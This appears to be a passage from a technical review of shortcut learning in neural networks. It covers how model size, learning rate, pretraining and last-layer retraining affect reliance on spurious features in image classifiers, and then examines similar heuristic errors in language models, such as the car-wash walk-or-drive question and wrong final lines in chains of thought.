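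A small model cannot memorise the conflicting examples, so it has to learn something about the birds or the hair to get them right. A large model can use the shortcut for most of the data and memorise the rest. These experiments show that size can undo the benefit of reweighting. Being small was not enough to avoid the shortcut, since worst-group accuracy was poor at every size with ordinary training.

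In simulations with 3,000 examples, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did worse on the worst group only if the agreeing examples were a large enough majority and the shortcut was at least as informative as the core feature. The larger models did better when there were equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting examples, or when the shortcut was replaced with noise.

This suggests discarding examples where the shortcut agrees with the label instead of giving more weight to examples where they conflict. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large model trained on a balanced subset containing less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it. But the large model then can't learn from most of the examples.

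*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* leaves open how model size affects ordinary training, where reliance on the shortcut is high anyway. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyzes that case mathematically, for regression and for models with more parameters than examples. It proves a trade-off between reliance on the shortcut and test loss, so using the shortcut can improve performance on data like the training set. Removing the shortcut's influence then worsens that performance, as with the blurry birds.

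### Learning rate

The learning rate, the size of each training step, also affects which feature a model relies on. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks of several designs at learning rates up to the point where training broke down, continuing until each network classified every training example correctly. Higher rates gave better accuracy on test sets in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label, whether the data were coloured digits, digits paired with small photographs, or artificial parities. A pretrained Swin Transformer, an image model with a different design from a ResNet, also had higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA at higher rates.

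Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to the confident errors on conflicting examples discussed earlier. Suppose 5% of the examples conflict with the shortcut and a network relies on the shortcut alone. If the margins are 2 on the agreeing examples and −2 on the conflicting ones, the conflicting examples supply 28% of the total pull on the weights, so the shortcut's weight keeps growing. If large steps have pushed the margins to 8 and −8, the conflicting examples supply more than 99%, and the next steps reduce the shortcut's weight sharply. Small steps rarely overshoot like this, so the network can keep the shortcut and gradually memorise the exceptions.

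Across datasets, accuracy after the shift correlated very strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from conflicting examples during training. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, since a high learning rate changes much else in a network. The small-batch randomness that Li and colleagues describe is another possible explanation, because larger steps amplify it too. High learning rates did at least as well as batch size, momentum, weight penalties and two specialised training methods on a combination of robustness, use of the core feature and how far the network could be compressed.

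### Pretraining

Pretraining can make the core feature available before training on the biased data begins. Lim and colleagues tested this with pictures of cats and dogs in which 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights relied mainly on fur colour. The same network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, relied mainly on species. By their measure, colour was more available than species in the first network and less available in the second.

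Pretraining on the right kind of object does not always stop a network from relying on the background. ImageNet also contains many birds, but Lim and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-18 classified only 47% of waterbirds on land correctly after training on Waterbirds. Hermann and colleagues found that changing the background's size or colour still altered the results of pretrained networks. The pretrained network may recognise birds less easily than cats and dogs, or the backgrounds may be more available than fur colour, but these experiments were not enough to determine which. They also used small networks pretrained on a single dataset, so it remains unclear whether much larger models with broader pretraining would rely on the background less.

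## Is the fault in the output weights or deeper in the network?

A network that recognises mallards but classifies one in a forest as a landbird may need only a new last layer. If the current layer gives the trees too much weight, reweighting the same internal features should correct the answer. If training has damaged the features, or never produced them, new weights will recover only part of the lost accuracy. Retraining the last layer works well enough on the usual benchmarks to have become a standard method, but several experiments have found damage that it does not repair.

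### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned their decoding test into a repair called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). They first train a network normally on all the training data, without using group labels. They then discard the last layer and keep the rest fixed. From held-out data they take every example of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. They fit a new last layer to this balanced set by logistic regression, repeat this for ten random samples in total, and average the resulting weights.

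The balanced set is small compared with the number of internal features, so an unrestricted fit could rely on accidental patterns. To prevent this, Kirichenko and colleagues add an L1 penalty to the loss:

average loss + penalty strength × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₂₀₄₈|)

This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the corresponding features no longer affect the answer. Its strength is the only setting that needs tuning.

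The table compares DFR with ordinary training and with Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the shortcut is a mention of a demographic group, such as a religion.

| Dataset | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: DFR | Worst group: Group DRO | Mean: ordinary | Mean: DFR | Mean: Group DRO |
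|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

DFR roughly matches Group DRO except on MultiNLI, where it is three points behind. It needs far fewer group labels, since Group DRO requires one for every training example and DFR requires them only for the held-out examples.

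The mean accuracies weight each group by its share of the training data, and DFR lowers them by 0.7 to 4.9 points. We would expect some loss if the shortcut was useful on data like the training set. But balancing the groups also balances the labels. More than three quarters of the training birds are landbirds, and the new layer is no longer biased toward that label, so the drop in mean accuracy is larger than the background's contribution alone.

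The examples from which a network learns the shortcut also improve its features. Kirichenko and colleagues compare DFR with training the whole network on only a balanced subset of the training data. Training on the subset gives a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds, 85.6% on CelebA and 68.9% on MultiNLI, three to six points below DFR.

### Texture and shape

Another of their tests used a shortcut that nobody had planted. Networks trained on ImageNet often classify an object by its surface texture even when its shape indicates a different object. Researchers measure this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape.

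An ordinary ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 21.4%. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet whose original textures were replaced by style transfer, and the shape bias rose to 34.0%. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the stylised images reaches 81.4%, so retraining the last layer produces about a fifth of that increase. The rest evidently requires different features.

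Texture is useful for recognising ordinary photographs, though, so a shape bias of 81.4% is not obviously the right target. The network trained from scratch on stylised pictures scores 60.3% on ImageNet, compared with 76.0% for the network trained on ordinary pictures. With a mixture of ordinary and stylised pictures, refitting the last layer gives a shape bias of 30.6% and training from scratch gives 34.7%, and both networks score about 74.5% on ImageNet. By that comparison, refitting the last layer achieves most of the change that training on stylised pictures can produce.

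### Why refitting works

DFR retrains the last layer from scratch and uses different data to do so. Earlier work had reported gains even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, which suggested that retraining from scratch helps by itself. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause of these gains in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

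Their first hypothesis involved neural collapse, in which a network trained for long enough gives all training examples of a class nearly identical internal features. Most examples in a class agree with the shortcut, so these would largely determine the shared features. Held-out examples do not collapse, so a new layer fitted to them might find a wide-margin boundary that ignores the shortcut.

The measurements did not support this. On four benchmarks, the features within each class stopped converging after the first few passes through the data and had not collapsed after more than three times the usual training. The refitted layer was still far from the maximum-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps.

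Group balance explained the results much better. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of conflicting to agreeing examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the training data and the held-out data. To make the comparison fair, they added the held-out examples to the training data for the network that was not refitted. Refitting clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it lowered accuracy when they were less balanced. On the benchmarks without rebalancing, refitting made no clear difference or made results worse. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so perfect balance is not always best.

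Hill and colleagues argue that some methods that appear to work without group labels balance the groups indirectly. One such method, Automatic Feature Reweighting, multiplies each held-out example's weight in the loss by e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label and γ is a setting. If p is 0.95 on agreeing examples and 0.05 on conflicting ones, a γ of 3.27 makes each conflicting example count 19 times as much as an agreeing one. If 5% of the examples conflict, they then have the same total weight as the other 95%.

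These results suggest that ordinary training had not fitted the last layer badly. Like the old layer, a new layer fitted to data with a 95% correlation gives the background about as much weight as such data justify. This may hold less well for networks that have memorised many conflicting examples. Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting on the original training data worked significantly worse than refitting on held-out data, and memorisation is a likely reason.

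### Training blocks on clean and skewed data

Retraining the last layer shows how much accuracy a small balanced set can recover, but not how much damage is in the earlier layers. Nikita Tsoy and Nikola Konstantinov measured that damage in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (October 2025) by training different parts of one network on different data. In their clean data, the shortcut does not predict the label. In the more skewed of their two versions of Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in about 99.6% of the pictures.

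They divide a network into six blocks, from the first layer to the final linear layer, and train two copies in parallel from the same starting weights. At each step, they draw a batch of clean examples and make a skewed version, here by changing the backgrounds. The first copy learns from the clean batch and the second from the skewed one. They then overwrite some blocks of the second copy with the same blocks from the first. The copied blocks have learned only from clean data, while the other blocks have learned from skewed data and adapted to the copied blocks at each step. Swapping the two kinds of data gives the opposite arrangement.

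The damage to be explained is the error of a fully skewed network minus that of a fully clean one, both measured on clean test data. Tsoy and Konstantinov define two quantities for any set of blocks:

shortcut encoding = error of the skewed network − error when these blocks learn from clean data and the rest from skewed data

core-feature forgetting = error when these blocks learn from skewed data and the rest from clean data − error of the clean network

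Encoding is therefore the damage that disappears when the rest of the network is trained on the skewed data but these blocks are not, and forgetting is the damage that occurs when only these blocks are trained on it.

A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet had an error of 2.1% on Waterbirds after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training, which is 16.1 points of damage. When only the last layer learned from clean data, a third of the damage remained, for an error of about 7.4%. This setup is close to DFR, but uses far more clean data than DFR normally has. When the last layer was trained on skewed data and the blocks before it on clean data, almost all the damage disappeared.

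To cause errors, the shortcut has to be easy to read from the internal features and also carry weight in the output. Preventing either removes most of those errors, so it makes little sense to divide the blame by percentage between the last layer and the earlier layers.

No single block accounted for all the damage. Tsoy and Konstantinov created a shortcut in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by blending a handwritten digit into one corner at three-quarters strength. Letting just one block learn from clean data removed at most 76% of the damage, and letting just one learn from skewed data caused at most 10%. The other blocks can evidently adapt to one that learns from different data.

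Tsoy and Konstantinov started with the first block and added one block at a time to see what each contributed. Encoding built up earlier in the network than forgetting, though the very first layer usually contributed little. Where it built up depended on the shortcut and the architecture. In a small vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another, about 80% of the encoding of the corner digit came from the second and third blocks. In three convolutional networks, the fourth block contributed most. For gender in CelebA, the fifth block contributed about 60% of the encoding in all four networks.

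Most of the forgetting came from the final linear layer. In the pretrained networks with the stronger skew, that layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting, depending on the dataset and architecture, and the block before it accounted for most of the rest. By the definition above, training only the final layer on clean data would remove 67% to 88% of the damage. Tsoy and Konstantinov emphasise that shortcut learning is spread throughout the network, but this part of their evidence also supports Kirichenko and colleagues.

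### When a new last layer is enough

In a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds from random weights, the last layer accounted for 66% of the damage, almost the same share as in the pretrained network. But the total damage was much greater, so training only the last layer on clean data would leave about 10 points of extra error, compared with 5 for the pretrained network. This fits the earlier finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that refitting the last layer of a Waterbirds network trained from random weights left its worst-group accuracy below 54%.

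Correlation strength has a similar effect. In the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the last layer's share of the damage rose from 64% under the weaker skew to 81% under the stronger one. The damage that a clean last layer could not remove also grew, from about 2 points to nearly 3. The stronger correlation therefore made both parts of the network worse, but the last layer's damage grew faster.

Architecture seems to affect where a network encodes the shortcut more than it affects whether a new last layer helps. Tsoy and Konstantinov take the differences between datasets and architectures as evidence that the choice of which layers to repair has to be made case by case. Their measurements partly predicted which layers would benefit from a different learning rate, but did not predict the effect of changing weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

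### Features that mix core and shortcut

A new last layer may also fall short because a single internal feature responds to both the bird and the background. Many convolutional networks mix the two just before the last layer. The final convolutional layer computes a value of each feature for each region of the picture, and the network then averages these values into a single number per feature.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, tested this explanation on Dominoes pictures, in which a digit is the shortcut and a small photograph is the core feature. They swapped the photograph for one from another example and measured how much the network's output changed. They then did the same with the digit and calculated the photograph's share of the two effects combined.

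| Network | Photograph's share of the effect |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR, also retraining the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| Attention in place of averaging | 95.2% |
| Trained on data without the correlation | 95.6% |

Most positions in the grids responded almost entirely to one half of the picture, but averaging them mixed the two halves. In the fourth row, Chew and Wang replaced the averaging step with an attention module, which calculates from each picture how much weight to give each position. They trained this module and the last layer on balanced data and left the convolutional layers unchanged. The resulting network performed almost as well as one trained without the correlation, so in this case the convolutional layers had kept the core feature and the averaging had made it hard to isolate.

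This repair suits Dominoes images because the core feature and the shortcut are always in separate places. Chew and Wang also report better results than DFR on six benchmarks. But attention to position should help less when the core feature and the shortcut overlap, as signs of hair colour and gender can in a portrait.

A linear layer can sometimes recover the bird signal from features that mix it with the background. Suppose one feature equals 2 × bird + background and another equals bird + 2 × background. Twice the first minus the second is 3 × bird, so the background cancels. The cancellation is less exact if the responses vary from picture to picture, and it can fail if the background changes how a feature responds to the bird.

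### Skin lesions

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to pictures of skin lesions from the ISIC archive, which the network has to classify as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign pictures show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To create the missing group, the researchers pasted patches into some of the malignant pictures in the held-out and test data.

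| Group | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The lowest accuracy rose from 64.4% to 77.7%, but the worst group changed from malignant to benign lesions without a patch. Much of the improvement may have nothing to do with patches. The ordinary network did equally badly on malignant lesions with and without a patch, so patches were probably not the main cause of those errors. Only 12% of the training pictures were malignant, which biases the network toward answering "benign", and fitting the new layer to balanced data removes that bias. In the two groups without patches, accuracy rose by 21 points on malignant lesions and fell by 17 on benign ones. Their average rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%, as expected if the new layer had mostly moved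 the threshold between the two answers.

In both classes, the new layer was also more accurate on images with a patch than on images without one. If it had treated every patch as evidence of a benign lesion, the pasted patches would have lowered its accuracy on malignant lesions. The pasted patches may look different from the real ones, in which case the layer could be using them as a new shortcut to the answer "malignant". Anyone who creates a missing group by editing images has to check for this.

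Le and colleagues also looked at heatmaps of the regions that affected individual neurons, the units that compute the internal features. Some neurons responded only to the patch and others only to the lesion. A third kind responded to the lesion in pictures without a patch, but to the patch when there was one. DFR gave a weight of zero to 96% of the neurons but kept some of this third kind. A linear layer cannot simply cancel this sort of interaction between patch and lesion. Le and colleagues caution, however, that the heatmaps may not be accurate.

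In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025), the same researchers, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, later compared convolutional networks, such as ResNet-18, with vision transformers, such as ViT-B/16. They scored each neuron by how much of its heatmap fell on the shortcut, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Network and data | Worst group before DFR | Worst group after DFR | Average score before | Average score after |
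|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, skin lesions | 37% | 71% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% | 82% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16, skin lesions | 16% | 76% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The ResNet had some neurons that responded almost entirely to the patch. Such neurons were hard to find in the transformer, where responses covered more of the picture. DFR helped both networks. It removed many neurons, but was no more likely to remove those that responded to the shortcut. Le and colleagues conclude that DFR combines the neurons differently but leaves the shortcut in the network.

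That is a fair description of the features, but the output may still depend much less on the shortcut than before. The score measures where a neuron responds, not the size or sign of its last-layer weight, so two neurons with high scores could cancel each other out. PruSC, which removes connections throughout the network, reached 73% worst-group accuracy on skin lesions with an average score of only 0.18. The network repaired with DFR has nearly the same worst-group accuracy, so the two are hard to tell apart by that measure.

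Removing connections can reduce accuracy when features are mixed. When Le and colleagues removed the parts of the ResNet that seemed to respond to patches, its accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%.

### Refitting as a diagnosis

Refitting a network's last layer takes minutes, so it is also a quick way to find out what is wrong with the network. If worst-group accuracy on new examples recovers after refitting, the internal features must have contained enough information about the core feature. As with decoding, this does not show that the original output used the information or that the network learned it from the task's own training data.

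The skin lesion example suggests a control for improvements from refitting the output layer. Researchers can refit the layer on held-out data that has equally common labels but keeps the original link between shortcut and label. If performance improves as much as it does when the link is removed, the problem was mainly the unequal label frequencies, not the shortcut.

Failure to recover is harder to interpret. The network may have learned the core feature poorly or not at all. It may also have learned the feature well in its earlier layers but mixed it with the shortcut before the last layer. Or the balanced set may be too small to fit a new layer reliably.

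Another possibility is a second shortcut that nobody labelled. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* describes pictures in which a photograph determines the label and a smaller image below it has two misleading properties: whether it shows a digit or an item of clothing, and whether it is red or green. If the group labels record only the first property, balancing the groups leaves the correlation between colour and label in place. The refitted network can then stop relying on whether the smaller image shows a digit or clothing but still fail because it relies on colour.

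Further retraining can narrow these possibilities. If retraining the last layer on a larger balanced set restores accuracy, the first set was too small. If accuracy recovers only when the averaging step or the last few layers can also change, the earlier layers probably contained the core feature in a form that the last layer could not separate. If accuracy recovers only after retraining the whole network, the feature was probably missing or badly degraded. But the more layers are free to change, the more likely it is that the network is learning the feature for the first time from the balanced data, in which case its success is weak evidence about the original network.

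## Do large language models fail in the same way?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

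The question resembles an image of a mallard in a forest. The purpose of the trip determines the answer, so it is the core feature. The short distance points to the wrong answer, as the trees do, presumably because people usually walk when a place is close. But distance is not always a shortcut, and when the trip is for coffee, it is a good basis for choosing between walking and driving.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Researchers can therefore treat a question about whether to walk or drive as a two-label classification and measure how much each fact in the question affects the answer.

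### The car wash at 14 distances

Li and colleagues did this with seven models whose weights are public: four sizes of Qwen3, the newer Qwen3.5-27B, and two sizes of GPT-OSS. They added the word "Final:" after each question and computed

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

The score is the log-odds of walking against driving, so a positive value favours walking and a negative one favours driving. The models generated no text in this test, so they could not write out reasoning before answering.

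With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8, where 13.8 means odds of about a million to one in favour of walking. Only GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving, with an average of −2.4.

Two similar questions were about filling the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across the three questions, the six models chose driving on 9 of 108 prompts, while GPT-OSS-120B chose it on 16 of 18. The answer to the tyre question is debatable, though, because driving on a flat tyre damages the wheel, and the same researchers elsewhere list it as an example of an infeasible plan.

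They then asked the same models about a car wash at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres and, for comparison, about walking or driving to a coffee shop at the same distances. If the need for the car decided the answer, the car-wash score would stay below zero and would not change with distance. If that need were only one of several influences on the answer, the car-wash scores would fall with distance just as the coffee scores do, but from a lower starting point.

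| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average shift | Correlation of the two curves | Shortest tested distance at which driving wins for the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 0.97 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 0.97 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 0.80 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 0.96 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 0.96 | 1 km |
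| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 0.94 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 0.92 | 10 m |

The results fit the second prediction much better. In every model, the car-wash scores fell with distance much as the coffee scores did, and they averaged 2.0 to 10.1 lower, depending on the model. Qwen3-32B still preferred walking to a car wash one kilometre away. This pattern matches the additive model for birds and backgrounds, with the trip's purpose and the distance each contributing to a total. For Qwen3.5-27B at 10 metres, changing the errand from coffee to a car wash lowered the score by 3.7, but changing the answer required a drop of more than 6.1.

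GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash right at every distance, but its curve has the same shape as the other models' curves. It hardly preferred walking even for coffee 10 metres away, so a reduction of 3.0 in its score was enough to make it choose driving. If its score for coffee had been 8.4, like Qwen3-32B's, it would still have recommended walking to the car wash after the same reduction. Its correct answers therefore depend on a weak preference for walking, and they aren't evidence that it handles the constraint differently from the other models.

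The additive description is only approximate. Any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate strongly, even if one is much flatter, so a strong correlation doesn't show that the gap between them is constant. In Qwen3-8B, the gap was 8.8 at 10 metres but only 4.9 on average. The constraint also seems to have made distance matter less in that model, at least over short distances.

The coffee and car-wash questions differ in wording as well as in the constraint. Only the car-wash question mentions a car, and the word "car" may raise the score for "drive" because the two words often occur together in text. Part of the shift could therefore come from word association, without the model working out where the car has to be.

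Li and colleagues also replaced either the distance or the purpose with a blank, a vaguer phrase or a contradictory one. In the car-wash question, changing the distance moved every model towards driving. Changing the purpose usually had a smaller effect, and not always in the same direction. The size of this difference depended heavily on the replacement text, so the researchers based their conclusions on the sweeps.

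Further sweeps on six of the models show that a constraint can outweigh a cue without removing its influence. One sweep varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not provide the service, and another varied how far someone would have to carry a heavy purchase. The curves with and without the constraint again had similar shapes, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.94. But the shift between them was larger relative to the cue's effect, so five models chose correctly at every price and four at every carrying distance.

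### A broader set of everyday questions

To find out how common such errors are, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark. Each scenario combines a goal, a tempting cue and an unstated constraint that makes the tempting option fail. The cue may be that the option is close, quick or cheap, or that its name sounds right for the job. They tested 14 models on 142 scenarios, with ten written answers to each, and used another language model to grade the answers. In a sample of 300 responses, two human graders agreed with its grades 89.7% of the time on average.

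| Constraint | Example | Mean accuracy over 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station does not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% |

The models answered 84.2% of the questions correctly, so their answers usually satisfied the constraint. Presence constraints were the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. Part of that difficulty may come from the cues, because the benchmark combines presence constraints only with cues about closeness or speed. Closeness was the hardest of the four cues, with 74.0% accuracy, compared with 83.3% to 91.2% for the others.

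GPT-OSS-120B, the model that had answered the car-wash sweep correctly, had the lowest overall accuracy on the benchmark, at 70.6%. On presence constraints it was right only 31.7% of the time. The benchmark uses different scenarios from the sweep and lets models write before they answer, but the result supports the view that the model's correct answers in the sweep did not reflect a general ability to handle such constraints.

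Accuracy also rose as the cue became weaker. In 19 scenarios with three versions of the same cue, the models were right 70.0% of the time with a strong cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. This agrees with the sweeps but is weaker evidence about the constraint than it appears. In the car-wash scenario, the weak version puts the car wash two miles away, where distance alone is a reason to drive. Those versions also leave out the purpose of the trip, so a model has to assume the person wants to wash a car.

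The strongest models make this error much less often. On presence constraints, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.6%, compared with 60.6% for GPT-5.4 and 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout. In July 2026, Li and colleagues tested ten models on CORE-100, a more tightly controlled set of questions with two options each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every presence question correctly. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was not in the earlier test, answered 96% correctly, and GPT-5.4 only 47%. The viral question may have been in some of these models' training data by then, and a model can also get such questions right by recommending the car for every errand.

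### What differs from image classifiers

The strength of the correlation in Waterbirds was set when the dataset was built, but nobody has published a comparable figure for the car wash example. Estimating one would require counting how often short distances accompany walking in each model's training text, and how often that text describes errands that require bringing the car. Later training on human feedback could also change how much distance affects a model's answer.

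Without that figure, we can't calculate how much weight the training data justify giving to distance. We therefore can't tell from the sweeps whether the models overweight distance or weight it rationally, as an ideal learner would weight the background when the birds are blurry.

The background is also irrelevant in every Waterbirds picture, so a repair can remove its influence. Removing the influence of distance from a language model would make its advice about coffee worse, because distance matters for some errands and not for others. The effect of distance therefore has to depend on the errand. A sum with fixed weights cannot represent this dependence, although it can still give the right answer when the constraint's contribution is large enough.

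A third difference is in the evidence for an override. The grey-background test showed that networks trained on Waterbirds could classify the bird. The car-wash sweeps show how a model's answer depends on two facts in the prompt, but not whether the model represents the need to bring the car. Li and colleagues therefore describe their claims as behavioural.

### Replacing a model's internal state

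Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, examined the internal workings of two of the open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used three versions of each of 100 scenarios from the Heuristic Override Benchmark. In one the constraint applies, in another it doesn't, and the third adds a sentence that states it. For the car wash, the version without the constraint might be a trip to buy a gift card there.

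They first trained a linear classifier to predict whether the constraint applied, using a model's activations at the last token of the prompt, after the model had read the whole question. On new scenarios, the classifier was 94.5% accurate for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% accurate for GPT-OSS-20B.

We may learn little about the constraint itself from these figures, because the paired questions also differ in wording. When Li and colleagues later audited 100 of the benchmark's pairs, only four met their standard for a close match, and the two versions differed in length by 10.2 words on average. A classifier could therefore rely on typical words or phrases. In GPT-OSS-20B, its accuracy had already reached 87.5% by the fourth of 24 layers, as we might expect if the wording alone were enough.

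To test whether the models use the information, the researchers applied activation patching, which works like Liao and Cao's replacement test on the pendulum network. They ran a model on one prompt, the donor, and saved its activations at a chosen point. They then ran the model on a second prompt, the recipient, and replaced its activations at the same point with the saved ones.

Li, Krishnan and Padman copied the last token's activations from the prompt that states the constraint into each of the other two versions, using the layer where decoding had worked best. They measured the log-odds of the correct answer before and after.

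| Model | Recipient prompt | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Constraint applies | +1.40 | +7.78 | +6.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | Constraint removed | +1.66 | +0.82 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Constraint applies | +0.49 | +0.42 | −0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Constraint removed | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.03 |

In Qwen3-14B, patching greatly strengthened the correct answer where the constraint applied and had little effect where it did not. In GPT-OSS-20B, patching had almost no effect. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that both models represent the constraint, but that this representation often fails to affect the decision. According to them, a patch can repair this in Qwen3-14B, while GPT-OSS-20B does not use the relevant signal at all.

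The activations in this experiment came from a prompt that stated the constraint, so the improvement in Qwen3-14B shows only that the model can use the constraint once it has been stated, not that it had inferred it from the original question. The behavioural results support this interpretation, since stating the constraint raised the accuracy of the model's written answers from 76.2% to 94.4%, whereas an irrelevant sentence in the same place lowered it to 69.4%.

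The patch also replaced everything the model had computed at the last token, not only the part that encodes the constraint. By layer 27 of 40, this could include a preference for "drive". Such a preference can't be the whole explanation, because the patch should then have pushed the prompts without a constraint strongly towards driving as well. But the experiment does not isolate the constraint as the cause. Shuffling the donors between scenarios would help to settle this. Li, Krishnan and Padman describe such a control but report no result for it.

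Qwen3-14B already favoured the correct answer before patching, by odds of about 4 to 1 on average. The average increase of 6.38 could come mainly from making correct answers more certain, so we can't tell from it how many wrong answers became right.

The missing effect in GPT-OSS-20B is equally hard to interpret. Before patching, its log-odds were close to zero in both kinds of prompt, so it barely favored either answer at the last token. The model may normally reach its answer later, while writing out its reasoning, in which case the donor's activations would contain no decision to transfer. Stating the constraint in words raised the accuracy of its written answers from 76.5% to 94.1%, almost the same gain as in Qwen3-14B. Information about the constraint can clearly affect this model's answers, but evidently not through the single state that the researchers replaced.

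### A wrong answer after correct steps

A misleading cue can also appear in a solution that a model reads. Language models often solve problems by writing out one step at a time, which researchers call a chain of thought. In standard collections of school mathematics problems, these chains usually end with a line that states the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested what happens when that line contradicts the correct steps before it. For example, a chain might calculate that three boxes of eight pencils contain 24 in total, then state that the answer is 26.

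Garcia gave each model a problem with a finished chain of steps and asked for the final answer. The steps are the core feature because they lead to the correct result. The stated answer is the shortcut, since it matches the steps in most written solutions.

| Model | Accuracy, correct final line | Accuracy, wrong final line | Repeated the wrong answer | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% | 500 |
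| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 100% | 200 |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 98% | 500 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 30% | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% | 100 |

The smallest model followed the wrong line in 63% of cases, and the two 7B models did so almost every time. The 32B model nearly always gave the answer the steps supported. Size may not explain the whole difference, because Garcia tested the three smaller models with a more emphatic version of the wrong line than the two larger ones. The 32B model could also solve 30% of the problems without seeing a chain, compared with about 5% for the smaller models, so it depended less on what it read.

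In a related experiment, Garcia combined correct or corrupted steps with a correct or wrong final line.

| Steps | Final line | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The models evidently use the steps, though the final line often outweighs them. When the final line is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and about 31 in the larger one. Garcia argues from these figures that the steps matter far less than the final line, since corrupting them lowers accuracy by at most five points when the line is correct. But accuracy is close to its maximum in that case, which leaves little room for the steps to make a difference.

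The four results are close to additive on the log-odds scale. In Qwen 2.5-3B, correct steps add about 3.5 to the log-odds of a correct answer, and a correct final line adds about 6.8. Adding the two predicts 99.8% accuracy when both are correct, and the observed accuracy was 100%. This is a weak test, because many other ways of combining them would also predict accuracy near 100%.

Following the final line may not be an error, since someone who hands over a finished solution and asks for the answer may only want the stated result copied. The test also provides little evidence about how models write their own solutions. Garcia found that models rarely settle on an answer early while generating a chain of steps, which suggests that they use the steps when they produce them themselves.

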